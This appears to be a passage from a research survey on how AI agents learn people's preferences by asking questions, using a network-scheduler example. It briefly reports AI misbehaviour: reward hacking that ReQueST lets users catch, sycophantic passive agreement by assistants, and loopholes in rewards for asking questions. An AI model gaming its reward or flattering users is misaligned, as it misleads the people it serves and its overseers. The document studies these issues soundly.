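Zhao and Jun's rule can require far fewer answers than a rule based only on margins of error. In one of their examples, each of d questions measures the weight of a single feature, and one weight is a small number ε while the rest are 1. The rule based only on margins of error measures every weight as precisely as the smallest one requires, so the number of answers grows as d/ε². Their rule needs about d + 1/ε². With ten features and ε = 0.1, that is 110 answers instead of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Zhao and Jun also give a more complicated algorithm and prove that the main term in its number of answers is close to the smallest possible.

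The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. The program's average prediction for "(1, 0) or (0, 1)?" is 50%, which makes the question look close to a tie, but an operator with a strong preference will find it easy. The recommendations do conflict over pairs that the person also finds nearly equal. At a difference of 0.1 with β = 1, people pick the better option only 52.5% of the time, so the program needs many independent answers. Collecting that many makes sense for a company that has many raters and whose reward model has to rank every pair correctly. An operator choosing a scheduler has little reason to settle such pairs, because picking the slightly worse of two almost equal policies makes almost no difference.

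### Questions that could change the policy

An agent that chooses questions by their information gain about the weights treats all uncertainty about them as worth removing. In the first version of the two-phone example, the agent would keep asking about the weight on delay even after two answers had settled that run B was the best choice.

The regret of a policy under given weights is the best reward available under those weights minus the reward of that policy. A program that uses *minimax regret* picks the policy whose largest regret, over all the weights that are still possible, is smallest. Suppose the scheduler can follow A, B or C, where C scores (0.3, 0.9). Under the three weightings, the largest regret is 0.36 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.36 for C, so the program picks B. If an answer rules out the throughput-heavy weighting, B's largest regret falls to 0.04. The program could then stop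 without finding out which of the other two weightings is right.

Regan and Boutilier use this to choose their yes-or-no questions about single rewards. The program keeps a lower and an upper bound for each reward. It multiplies the gap between the bounds by how often the chosen policy would collect that reward, then does the same for the rival policy that could outperform it by the most. It asks about the reward with the largest product and sets the threshold halfway between the bounds, so either answer halves the gap.

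In tests on random problems with 50 unknown rewards, this rule found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. By then the gaps still added up to 67.8% of their original total. A rule that always asked about the widest gap cut the total to 15.6%, but its policies improved more slowly. In a small problem of dividing computing resources between two servers, which is similar to dividing spectrum between slices, the program came close to the best policy after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the 900 rewards. However, the method takes a lot of computation, assumes that every answer is correct, and guards against the worst case even when that case is improbable.

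*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* combines the interest in policies with probabilities. Its rule, IDRL for short, has two steps:

1. Among policies that might be optimal, find the two whose difference in return is most uncertain.
2. Ask the question whose answer is expected to reveal most about that difference.

To find the policies in step 1, the program draws several reward functions that fit the answers so far and trains a policy on each. The paper illustrates the idea with a robot that can collect food along one of two routes. The robot doesn't know how much the person likes any of the four foods. Both routes pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot only needs to ask about the apple and the corn to choose a route.

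In one test, a simulated robot had to move along a corridor and stop at a target. The program could ask for 20 ratings of short clips. The table shows how far the resulting policy fell short of the best policy.

| Rule | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, candidate policies trained only once | 7.6 | 12 |

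Choosing questions by information gain about the reward did no better here than choosing them at random, because it spread the questions over the whole corridor. With IDRL, the agent first asked about clips near the robot's starting point and moved on as the policy improved. IDRL took about 40 hours of computing time per run, compared with two or three for the other rules. The reduction in questions also depends on the agent staying in the same environment. If an operator later moves the scheduler to a stadium, rewards that the agent never asked about may start to matter.

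### Where the questions come from

The best question in the scheduler table compares (1, 0), the highest throughput with the worst delay, to (0, 1), the lowest throughput with the best delay. Perhaps no scheduler can produce either outcome. A selection rule can only pick from questions the program can show, and these come from three places.

The behaviour that people compare usually comes from the agent's own runs, but an untrained agent has little worth showing. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore lets the agent explore before anyone answers a question, rewarding it for reaching states unlike those it has already visited, so that the first comparisons show varied behaviour. *PEBBLE* also recalculates the rewards of all stored experience whenever the reward model changes, so the agent can keep learning from old runs.

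The second source is a stored pool of recorded runs. A thousand runs give 499,500 possible pairs to ask about, and network operators keep plenty of logs. But logs from a well-run network contain few disasters, so the program may never learn how bad a disaster is.

Invented behaviour can fill that gap. The method in Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, called ReQueST, first learns from random exploration how the environment responds to actions. It then uses this model to compose trajectories that never happened, and asks the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. Each trajectory maximises

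score + λ × (log of the trajectory's probability under the model)

A large λ keeps the invented behaviour realistic, while a small one allows stranger examples. The program alternates between four scores:

- **Uncertainty** is the average distance between each network's prediction and the ensemble's average. For a single label, this gives the same number as information gain with the networks as the candidates.
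- **High predicted reward** shows the user what the model considers excellent, so the user can catch reward hacking before any agent acts on it.
- **Low predicted reward** produces examples of danger, which are otherwise rare in the data.
- **Novelty** favours trajectories unlike those that the user has already labelled.

Reddy and colleagues tested this in a square world with a goal in one corner and a trap in the opposite corner. During training the agent started near the goal, so methods that asked only about real runs never showed the user the trap. In the test, agents started near the trap, and those trained by these methods failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state without visiting the trap to ask about it, and its agent never entered an unsafe state.

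The random exploration used to train the model may itself be dangerous. Reddy and colleagues point out that one model can serve many later tasks, and that safe demonstrations or records of past failures could replace the exploration. For a network, an existing simulator could do the same job. An operator could then judge an invented run in which emergency calls wait behind video traffic, without making any real caller wait. Invented questions still have to make sense to the person answering them. In a car-racing game, ReQueST did best when it kept its trajectories realistic, but in the world with the trap it had to be able to place the agent anywhere.

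A question can also compare results instead of behaviour. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked people to compare outcomes of a whole system for allocating donor hearts. Each option was a made-up combination of results such as deaths on the waiting list, survival after transplant and equity. It didn't have to be achievable by any existing policy. The program keeps the region of weights on these results that fits the answers, and chooses questions that cut through the region's centre. A slower procedure with a guaranteed limit on the number of questions then completes the search.

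Participants needed about 40 questions each. Zilberstein and colleagues combined the answers into one objective and optimised an allocation policy for it. The new policy reached 95% of what was possible with perfect hindsight, compared with 66% for current US policy. The current policy was not designed for that objective, so the comparison favours the new one. Still, real people's answers to a planned series of questions were enough to optimise a policy, and a network operator would want the same from questions about throughput, delay and energy.

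### Questions about what earlier teaching missed

Information gain measures only the program's uncertainty, so the program can go a long time without asking about a confident mistake. A program that starts from demonstrations can be confidently wrong about features that the person neglected, and it then uses its early questions to correct those mistakes.

Merker and colleagues' program avoids this by starting afresh on those features. It chooses questions by ordinary information gain, so it automatically asks about those features, where most of the remaining uncertainty is. They tested it on simulated robot arms, one carrying a utensil past a stove and another carrying coffee past a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractions. They left one or two relevant features out of the demonstrations, which gave 20 combinations, and ran each five times.

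The largest improvement over the standard method in any combination was 30.8%, after four questions. The average improvement was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. When the program wrongly reset a feature it had learned well from the demonstrations, it started out worse and had to relearn that feature.

In the user study, 12 participants answered questions about the coffee robot under four conditions: with the improved starting beliefs, with an explanation of which feature to focus on, with both, and with neither. In each condition, each participant answered ten questions for each of two tasks. Either change alone improved the learned reward by a similar amount, and using both improved it most. Explanations also made the questions easier and reduced the workload participants reported from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

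This setup favoured the method. A program had generated the faulty demonstrations, and the researchers specified which feature was missing rather than having the method identify it. Participants heard the four objectives before each condition and watched three examples of good behaviour. The study therefore shows that targeted questions help when the diagnosis is right, but not how often the diagnosis would be right with human demonstrations.

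In simulations with one neglected feature, however, results with explanations improved at first and then declined. An operator who looks only at delay reveals that shorter is better, but not how much throughput a shorter delay is worth. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. When participants ranked the four conditions, they showed no clear preference for having explanations. A scheduler's goal consists almost entirely of trade-offs between features, so an instruction to focus on one feature would suit only the first few questions.

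### When each question needs a trial

Showing someone two recordings takes seconds. Comparing two settings of a wearable device, such as a powered leg brace, takes much longer because the person has to walk with each one. The program also doesn't know in advance how a setting will affect that person's body, so it can't directly choose which two outcomes to compare.

In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026), the program learns two models at once. One predicts what a setting will do to the person, and the other predicts which outcomes the person prefers. The person compares each new setting with the previous one, so every question takes one new trial. To score a setting, the program simulates the possible outcomes and answers, updates both models for each, and calculates how much uncertainty would remain about a group of other settings that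 the person might find about as good as the current one. Park and Collins call this rule boundary lookahead.

The test used 30 simulated users whose preferences depended on eight outcomes. The goal was to predict a user's preference correctly at least 90% of the time.

| Rule | Questions needed | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 32 hours |
| Information gain | 563 | 19 hours |
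| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 14 hours |

The test included many pairs whose two options were almost equally good. When Park and Collins counted only pairs with a moderate or large difference, boundary lookahead needed about 50 questions, or less than two hours. Most of the 14 hours would therefore go to telling apart settings that the user likes almost equally.

With the largest number of outcomes Park and Collins tried, information gain needed more questions than random selection. They suggest that it was selecting questions about remote parts of the space, where the models disagreed but had so little data that their predictions were only guesses. Boundary lookahead kept its advantage, but the two rules did about equally well when the program had to pick the best setting from the full range. Lookahead was better when new restrictions ruled out some settings and the program had to choose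 again without asking more questions.

A network operator faces a similar problem if a question requires running a new policy on live traffic. A good simulator would largely avoid this problem, which is one reason to ask about simulated runs first.

### Does choosing beat asking at random?

Choosing pairs at random can work better than choosing them by ensemble disagreement. Christiano and colleagues compared the two methods in one test. They concluded that disagreement was a crude measure and that using it made the results worse in some tasks.

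*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, also reports mixed results. Its simulated teachers can make mistakes, skip questions, call two clips equal or judge mainly by the end of a clip. With PEBBLE as the learning method, rules based on uncertainty beat random selection on some tasks, but not on harder ones such as making a four-legged robot walk. Rules designed to cover many kinds of behaviour did no better than random selection and took longer to run.

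Part of the reason may be that a question can improve the reward model without helping the agent. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Hu, Li and colleagues argue that selection rules often pick old behaviour that the current policy will never return to. Suppose the scheduler has learned to keep delay below 50 ms. The reward networks may still disagree strongly about two early runs with delays of 300 and 400 ms, but asking a person to compare them would hardly affect how the scheduler now shares out its slots. Hu and colleagues instead draw pairs from the agent's most recent runs, and report that this simple change makes better use of the answers.

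ReQueST succeeded by doing the reverse, asking about places the agent had never been. Such questions prepare the agent for a different starting point or a rare danger, while questions about recent behaviour help it improve on what it already does. IDRL uses a calculation to choose its questions. In a larger test with eight simulated robots and 1,400 comparisons, it learned faster than random selection on average, but did worse on a few robots, including one that runs on two legs.

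More accurate reward models don't guarantee better policies either. Zhou and Biyik's five methods differed in how well they predicted answers, but the policies trained on their rewards were about equally good, and equal to or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. For an operator who only wants a good scheduler, better predictions may not be worth much extra computation.

Almost all these comparisons use simulated teachers. Regan and Boutilier, Park and Collins, Reddy and colleagues and the IDRL experiments used no human answers, and Zhou and Biyik's main results come from answers that a program generated with the Bradley–Terry model. When Zhou and Biyik tried labels from crowd workers, none of their five methods predicted the answers well, which they attribute to differences between the workers' preferences. A simulated teacher that follows the learner's own formula favours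 information gain, because the rule then uses the correct reliability for each answer. If the operator's true β were 1 instead of 5, comparing A with B would yield about 0.009 bits instead of 0.18, and the program would greatly overestimate how much it had learned.

The studies with people are small or compare only a few rules for choosing questions. Bıyık and colleagues' participants favoured information gain over volume removal, and Merker and colleagues' 12 participants taught the robot better when the questions addressed a known gap. Neither study included random questions for comparison, so the evidence that a good rule saves people time over asking at random still comes mainly from simulation.

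## Can the agent ask in ordinary language?

A comparison of two runs records which one the operator prefers, but not why. Suppose the operator of the two-phone cell picks run B over run A and adds, "A breaks our promise to keep delay under 20 ms. Below 20 ms, I only care about throughput." The choice alone isn't enough to tell whether B or C is best. With the explanation, we can tell that B is best, because we know both the limit on delay and what matters within it.

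Language models can interpret such explanations and write questions of their own. Some systems use them to interview people, infer their preferences and produce a description of those preferences. In others, a language model writes reward functions, people compare the behaviour of the agents trained with them, and the comparison leads to a new reward function. A language model that works as an assistant can also ask about an unclear request before acting on it, though the answer usually affects only that task. Ericsson's intent interpreter does not ask questions.

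### A five-minute interview

A short description of what someone wants is often not enough. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a person who says they enjoy articles about tennis, who may follow the tournaments or may want to improve their serve. They propose *generative active task elicitation* (GATE), in which a language model makes up questions during the conversation. They had GPT-4 invent examples for the person to judge, ask yes-or-no questions, or ask open questions.

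The study had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which articles people would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants answered GPT-4's questions for five minutes, while others wrote a description of their preferences. For the articles, two further groups labelled examples from an existing collection. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from their earlier answers, descriptions or labels.

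Li and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-4 assigned to each person's actual judgement. By this measure, interviews did better than written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than written descriptions in all three subjects, although the difference on the moral questions could have been due to chance. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less demanding.

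For email addresses, predictions based on written descriptions were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, but later accepted user@domain.edu. People can state a rule that they don't follow, and a question about a particular case gives them a chance to notice.

A GATE interview produces a transcript, which Li and colleagues used to predict judgements, not to train an agent. To turn a transcript into a reward for the scheduler, a language model would have to score recorded runs based on the operator's answers, or translate those answers into a formula.

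### Words from a language model, weights from Bayes' rule

In GATE, GPT-4 picks its questions without calculating what it still needs to find out. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, leave that calculation to a separate program. Their method, OPEN, works as follows for news articles:

1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter to a reader, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
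2. The program gives each feature's weight a probability distribution centred on zero. Features that GPT-4 ranked higher get a wider distribution, so the program considers larger weights for them, whether positive or negative.
3. The program considers pairs of options, each with two of the ten features, and picks the pair with the highest information gain.
4. GPT-4 turns this pair into a question in plain English, with a made-up article to illustrate each option.
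5. The person chooses, and the program updates the weights using the Bradley–Terry model.

About 40 people tried each version of the method and then chose between two real articles 15 times. The Bayesian program predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did from a transcript of the same answers. It also learned more from its own questions than from comparisons that GPT-4 invented without help. The wording mattered too, since the program learned much less from participants' answers when they had to interpret lists of features themselves.

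GPT-4's open questions were far more useful to GPT-4 than either kind of comparison. The Bayesian program couldn't use open questions because it had no formula for how likely a person with given weights was to write a particular sentence. OPEN still had the best overall score, but that score measures how fast predictions improved from each method's starting point, so it doesn't show which method ended up most accurate.

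Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten features. These rankings predicted their choices poorly, while the learned weights did better. The scheduler example shows why a ranking may not be enough. With the weight on throughput fixed at 1, an operator whose weight on delay is 1.2 and one whose weight is 3 would both say that delay matters more, but run B is best for the first operator and run C is best for the second.

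OPEN's weights have the same form as the scheduler's reward, w·φ, so an agent could train on a reward that uses them. The study used the weights only to predict choices between articles, and its features were either present or absent. A version for networks would have to ask about amounts, such as how much throughput the operator would give up for 10 ms less delay.

### Reward functions written by a language model

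Eureka (Ma et al., 2023) has a language model write and revise reward functions, much like Reward Copilot, the system for tuning computer servers. But Eureka needs a true score for the task to pick the best agent, and people often can't supply one.

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *ICPL*, replaced that score with a person's choices. The name stands for In-Context Preference Learning. "In-context" means that the language model learns from text added to its input, while its own settings stay the same. The method has five steps:

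1. **Write.** GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes reward functions until it has six that run.
2. **Train.** Reinforcement learning trains a separate policy on each function, and the program makes a video of each policy.
3. **Ask.** A person watches the six videos and picks the best and the worst.
4. **Report.** The program shows GPT-4 the two corresponding reward functions and the values that each of their terms took during training. It also includes training records of earlier winners and a summary of how the winning functions have changed.
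5. **Rewrite.** GPT-4 writes six new functions, and the process repeats for five rounds in total.

Yu and colleagues measure the person's effort in two-way comparisons. Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the remaining five takes four, so five rounds take 45. Choosing among the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49. In practice, the person watches 30 videos and makes 11 choices.

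ICPL has no rationality coefficient and keeps no probabilities for different goals. GPT-4 has to work out from the code and the training records why the person might have preferred one video. The questions depend on which six functions GPT-4 writes, and Yu and colleagues found that results are worse if the first six are too similar.

### How much did the answers contribute?

The table gives scores on four simulated robot tasks, of which the first two involve walking and the other two involve turning an object in a robot hand. In the "no feedback" column, GPT-4 wrote as many reward functions but received no answers, and the program kept the best one. Yu and colleagues ran each method five times in simulation and reported the highest score.

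| Task | PEBBLE, 15,000 comparisons | GPT-4, no feedback | ICPL with people | ICPL with a simulated teacher | Eureka, using the true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 8.5 | 9.4 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 10.9 |
| Humanoid robot | 6.2 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| Shadow Hand | 0.2 | 9.5 | 10.7 | 13.2 | 11.5 |
| Allegro Hand | 0.3 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 25.0 | 25.3 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that ICPL reduces the number of questions by a factor of at least 30. But GPT-4 beat PEBBLE on all four tasks without receiving any answers. Most of the advantage must therefore come from GPT-4's prior knowledge of such tasks and its access to the simulator's code, neither of which PEBBLE had at the start.

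The answers helped, especially with the Shadow Hand. Answers from people helped less, partly because people couldn't always tell from the videos how well a policy was doing. For the humanoid, the improvement from 8.3 to 8.4 is much smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers left out a task in which a robot dog follows random commands, because viewers couldn't tell whether it was obeying.

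A more revealing test was to make a humanoid robot "jump like a real human", for which nobody had a formula. Many reward functions produced a robot that got off the ground by raising one leg and pushing off with the other, which a simple measure of height would have counted as a success. In the first round, a volunteer instead chose a robot that tried to use both legs but never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the robot bent both legs and lowered its upper body before jumping. Of 20 new volunteers, 17 preferred its jump to the best one GPT-4 had produced without feedback. The first volunteer's judgement clearly supplied something that the task description did not, but this is a single success, since the new volunteers compared only one pair of videos.

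Of the methods described here, ICPL comes closest to what a network operator would need, because people's answers change the reward function and a new policy is then trained on it. An operator could watch six simulated schedulers and choose the best and worst. ICPL would probably need more rounds than it does for well-known robot tasks, since GPT-4 may know less about a particular company's network. Participants also had to wait several hours for each round of training.

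### Rewarding a model for useful questions

If someone asks for a pasta recipe, an assistant can ask a clarifying question, such as whether they eat meat. The reply changes the recipe but not the reward function that trained the assistant. According to *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), RLHF does little to encourage such questions because it mainly rewards the immediate response, and a direct answer looks more helpful than a question.

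Researchers therefore add a reward for asking. Training usually needs a simulated user who knows something the assistant doesn't. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, had GPT-4 invent people, such as the owner of a small bistro who enjoys art, and write an ideal answer to each person's request. A smaller model saw only the request. It held ten practice conversations with a simulated version of the person, asking up to three questions in each. The reward for a conversation was

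log P(ideal answer | request and conversation)

The researchers trained the small model on its questions from the best conversation, the one whose replies made the ideal answer easiest to predict. After two rounds, its answers beat the original model's on 72% of tasks. Training only on the questions made it worse at answering, so the researchers also trained it on answers.

CollabLLM's reward also takes the user's time into account:

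reward = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement

The length is the amount of text in the conversation, λ sets the penalty for it, and another language model scores engagement from 0 to 1. The program judges a response by simulating the next few turns of the conversation and averaging the reward, so a question can score well if it leads to a better result later.

The best-known version of CollabLLM solved 13.0% of coding problems and 16.5% of mathematics problems, compared with 11.0% and 12.5% for a model simply told to ask questions. In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. Participants described the ordinary models as passively agreeing with them, a behavior related to sycophancy.

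### Questions that people can answer

Some questions only add confusion. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied this with reports of software faults. They removed details from each report, let a model ask questions, and passed the answers to a separate coding agent. Their question-writing model, CLARITI, trains on the average of four scores:

- the share of questions that the report hasn't already answered
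- the share that aren't generic or repetitive
- the share that the user could answer
- the importance of the information requested, based on how strongly each kind of information predicted success in earlier tests

If a set of questions scores too low on one of the first tests, it gets no credit for the later ones. The table shows the results on 250 faults.

| Questions from | Faults fixed | Average number of questions |
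|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI trained without the score for answerable questions | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI trained without the score for importance | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI led GPT-5 by only three faults, so its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. Without the score for answerable questions, asking hardly helped. "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" is a bad question because few users could answer it, even though the answer would be useful. Even the fully trained model scored only 0.37 for answerability, about the same as GPT-5. GPT-5 also played the user and had the complete report, so the test doesn't show how patient or well informed a real user would be.

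Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tested their method with people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details, and rewarded a model for the share it recovered by asking. With simulated users, training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained and untrained models each recovered about 14%, so the improvement came from asking rather than from better guesses.

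Then 76 people tried to recreate pictures by describing them and answering questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, the results matched the pictures more closely. People answered 2.81 questions on average instead of 4.90, and each picture took 440 seconds instead of 534. However, they read and wrote more words in total because the questions and answers were longer, so the drop in the number of questions overstates how much effort they saved.

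Other recent methods give credit for each question separately. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), Li, Wu and Meng score each question by comparing how probable the correct answer is with and without the user's reply. They add a separate reward for recognising whether a request is ambiguous, because models that were only told to ask either questioned every request or asked something vague. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly measures how far a reply moves the model's belief towards the user's true goal. Unlike the information gain used to select comparisons, this measure requires the training program to be given the true goal in advance.

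Rewards for asking can have loopholes too. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which covers questions about images, gives part of its reward for typical question wording and for keywords such as "country" or "city", so a question could earn that part without being useful. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes HiL-Bench, a newer benchmark that takes off points both for asking too much and for failing to ask when necessary. The same paper describes LHAW, a set of 285 tasks with missing information, on which models differ widely in how they seek clarification.

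### How often agents ask in practice

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of 500,000 sessions. On complex tasks, the agent also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The software company Cosmic puts the figures at 16.4% of turns for questions and 7.1% for interruptions.

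The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request. But many stops had nothing to do with the user's goal, including the 21% to collect test results or other diagnostic information and the 12% to request passwords or access. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories. Anthropic notes that some questions may have been unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features may have prompted some of them.

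Other agents often continue without asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search many sources and write a report, on requests with missing information. Most often the agents didn't recognise that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and continued. This lets the user spot a wrong guess, but only after the agent has done the work.

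Missing information often causes trouble in ordinary chats. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, excluding agent products such as Claude Code. They found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of them. The source was an under-specified request in 18.8% of those cases. In another 42.0%, the user left something out and Claude then misread the request. Together, these two groups make up about 30% of all the conversations.

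A good clarifying question might have prevented some of these problems, but the study can't show how many. In 72.9% of the conversations with friction, users tried to fix the misunderstanding themselves, for example by correcting Claude or supplying what was missing. The percentages also depend on how Claude labelled the conversations. The researchers couldn't read them for privacy reasons, so they tested their labels on public chats. Anthropic (2026), which ran the analysis for them, reports that some labels that worked on the public chats produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's conversations.

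### What people leave unsaid

People often omit what seems obvious to them. In the study by Pranav M R and colleagues, participants left out details that mattered even though they could look at the target picture the whole time. An operator describing the ideal scheduler might never mention that emergency calls must get through. A language model may fill this gap correctly by assuming the operator wants what most operators want, but that assumption causes mistakes when someone's wishes are unusual.

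The interview studies show signs of this problem. A participant in Handa and colleagues' study complained that the chatbot ignored much of what they wrote, as if it had its "own 'agenda'", and the transcript supported the complaint. OPEN has a related weakness, because GPT-4 lists the features before the person has said anything. If the list leaves out emergency calls, the questions won't mention them, so the person's answers can't give them any weight.

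Simulated users can hide such failures during training. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 imitated people's answers about articles and email addresses well, but not their moral judgements. In STaR-GATE, GPT-4 generated both the simulated users and the ideal answers, so the reward favours questions that help a model satisfy users as GPT-4 portrays them.

Questions can also influence the preferences they are supposed to reveal. Li and colleagues checked for this by comparing the later judgements of people interviewed by GPT-4 with those of people who had written descriptions. They found no sign of a shift, but the interviews lasted only five minutes. They also compared the share of each group that answered "yes", so changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. They didn't test deliberately leading questions. "How much throughput would you sacrifice to fix the delay?" assumes that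 the delay needs fixing, whereas showing runs A and B side by side does not.

People may also revise a clear instruction after seeing the behaviour it produces. An operator who asked for delay under 20 ms and as much throughput as possible may get a scheduler that holds delay at 19 ms all day. This meets the request, but the operator may only discover that they dislike it when they see the run.

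## When is a question worth its cost?

An operator could catch more of these surprises by watching more runs and answering more questions, but that takes time. A question is worth asking only if the answer improves the agent's behaviour enough to justify the time spent on it, and stays in use long enough for the improvement to add up.

### What a question costs

People can compare two short video clips in a few seconds, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors did, but comparisons that require careful reading take longer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes reward models for language models, reports 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each. Robot recordings are also slow to judge. In *FARPLS* (2024), people compared 115 pairs in sessions of 90 to 120 minutes, which is about a minute per pair, including instructions and loading time.

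The price per answer can be misleading because some answers are useless. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid crowdworkers $40.98 per 100 examples to judge whether "they" meant one person or several. They had to discard the work of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75 per 100, which made them cheaper per usable answer.

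Few people can judge a scheduler's behaviour, and experts cost more than crowdworkers. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which compares ways to label opinions in text, describes large-scale expert labelling as costly and limited by the number of experts available. At an assumed $60 an hour, a network engineer who takes a minute per comparison costs $1 per answer.

People who answer an agent's questions can spend more time waiting than answering. In an experiment with a simulated hopping robot in *RIME* (2024), the training program paused whenever it needed answers. Each person spent about 20 minutes on the task, but only about five of those labelling. The agent learned nothing while it waited for the person. Questions also interrupt other work, and a person's two-hundredth comparison is probably more tiring than the first.

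### What an answer is worth

The *value of a question* is the agent's expected reward if it hears the answer before choosing a policy, minus its expected reward if it chooses now. This value is zero if no answer would change the policy, whereas information gain can still be positive.

Suppose the scheduler can follow only behaviour A or B, and the program still gives equal probability to the weightings (0.8, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8). Averaged over the three weightings, A's reward is 0.60 and B's is 0.65, so the program picks B if it doesn't ask.

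| What the program finds out | What the scheduler does | Expected reward per period |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | 0.65 |
| The operator's answer to "A or B?" | Whichever the operator picked | 0.68 |
| The true weighting | A for (0.8, 0.2), otherwise B | 0.72 |

With β = 5, the program predicts a 45% chance that the operator will pick A. That answer would raise the probability of the throughput-heavy weighting to 0.55, giving A an expected reward of 0.68 against 0.61 for B. Switching to A would then gain about 0.066 per period. Since this happens in 45% of cases, the average gain is 0.03. If the operator picks B, the question gains nothing because the scheduler does what it would have done anyway.

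If asking for the comparison reduces reward by 1 unit, the agent recovers that loss after 1/0.03, or about 34 periods. If each period is one hour, this takes about a day and a half for a single cell, or less than two hours for a policy that runs in 20 similar cells. Even a perfect answer gains only 0.073 per period, so no question that reduces reward by 1 unit is worth asking if the policy will run for fewer than 14 periods.

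The hard part is expressing the cost of a question in units of reward. One unit here is the difference between the worst and best possible service over a whole period. Somebody has to decide how much service a minute of the operator's time is worth, and that judgement is part of the goal.

### Paying to see the reward

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, build the cost of asking into the learning problem. At each step, the agent chooses an action and also decides whether to pay a fixed cost c to see the reward. It earns the reward either way. The agent tries to maximise

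total reward, seen or unseen − c × number of times it paid

The simplest case is a *multi-armed bandit*, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among several options with unknown average rewards. The best plan is to ask questions for a while and then stop for good, because once the agent chooses not to ask, it enters the next round knowing nothing new and with fewer rounds left in which to use an answer.

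Working out exactly when to stop asking is practically impossible. If each reward is either 0 or 1, the agent's knowledge is a count of successes and a count of failures for each option. With K options and n rounds, the number of possible combinations of counts grows as n^(2K), and an exact solution has to specify what the agent should do in each. One of Krueger and colleagues' experiments had six options and 10,000 rounds, for which n^(2K) is 10⁴⁸.

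Krueger and colleagues point out that an agent that asks only when the next answer alone is worth more than it costs will stop too early, because one more observation seldom changes which option looks best. The scheduler has the same problem. Suppose the operator has just picked B. Repeating the question once has no value on its own, since B would stay slightly ahead even if the operator now picked A. But if the operator picked A twice in a row, the program would switch. That possibility makes two more questions worth about 0.011 per period, assuming that the operator's errors are independent. Over 1,000 periods, that is a gain of about 11 units for a cost of at most 2.

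Krueger and colleagues' own rule therefore estimates m, the number of answers needed to change the agent's mind about which option is best. The agent pays if

c × m < α × (expected loss from committing to the current favourite now)

where α is a setting that controls how readily it pays. This rule never quite beat the best alternative at either of the two costs they tried, 2 and 50. However, it worked reasonably well at both, while rules that ignored the cost sometimes did badly.

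In longer tasks, some rewards aren't worth asking about at all, like the cherry on both of the robot's routes in the IDRL example. Krueger and colleagues tested a corridor that ended in a fork, where only the two states beyond the fork could affect the agent's choice. The scheduler likewise has no reason to ask how much the operator dislikes a delay in the wired part of the network, because that delay is the same whichever phone it serves.

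To identify such rewards, the program compares the policy it would choose if it knew a particular reward with the policy it would choose without knowing it. The difference in return is the value of that information, and the number of times the agent pays is proportional to

value of the information × episodes remaining / c

This method worked better than the alternatives at the fork, but it led the agent to ask too often in a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end. In that chain, an agent that never asked did remarkably well when the cost of asking was high.

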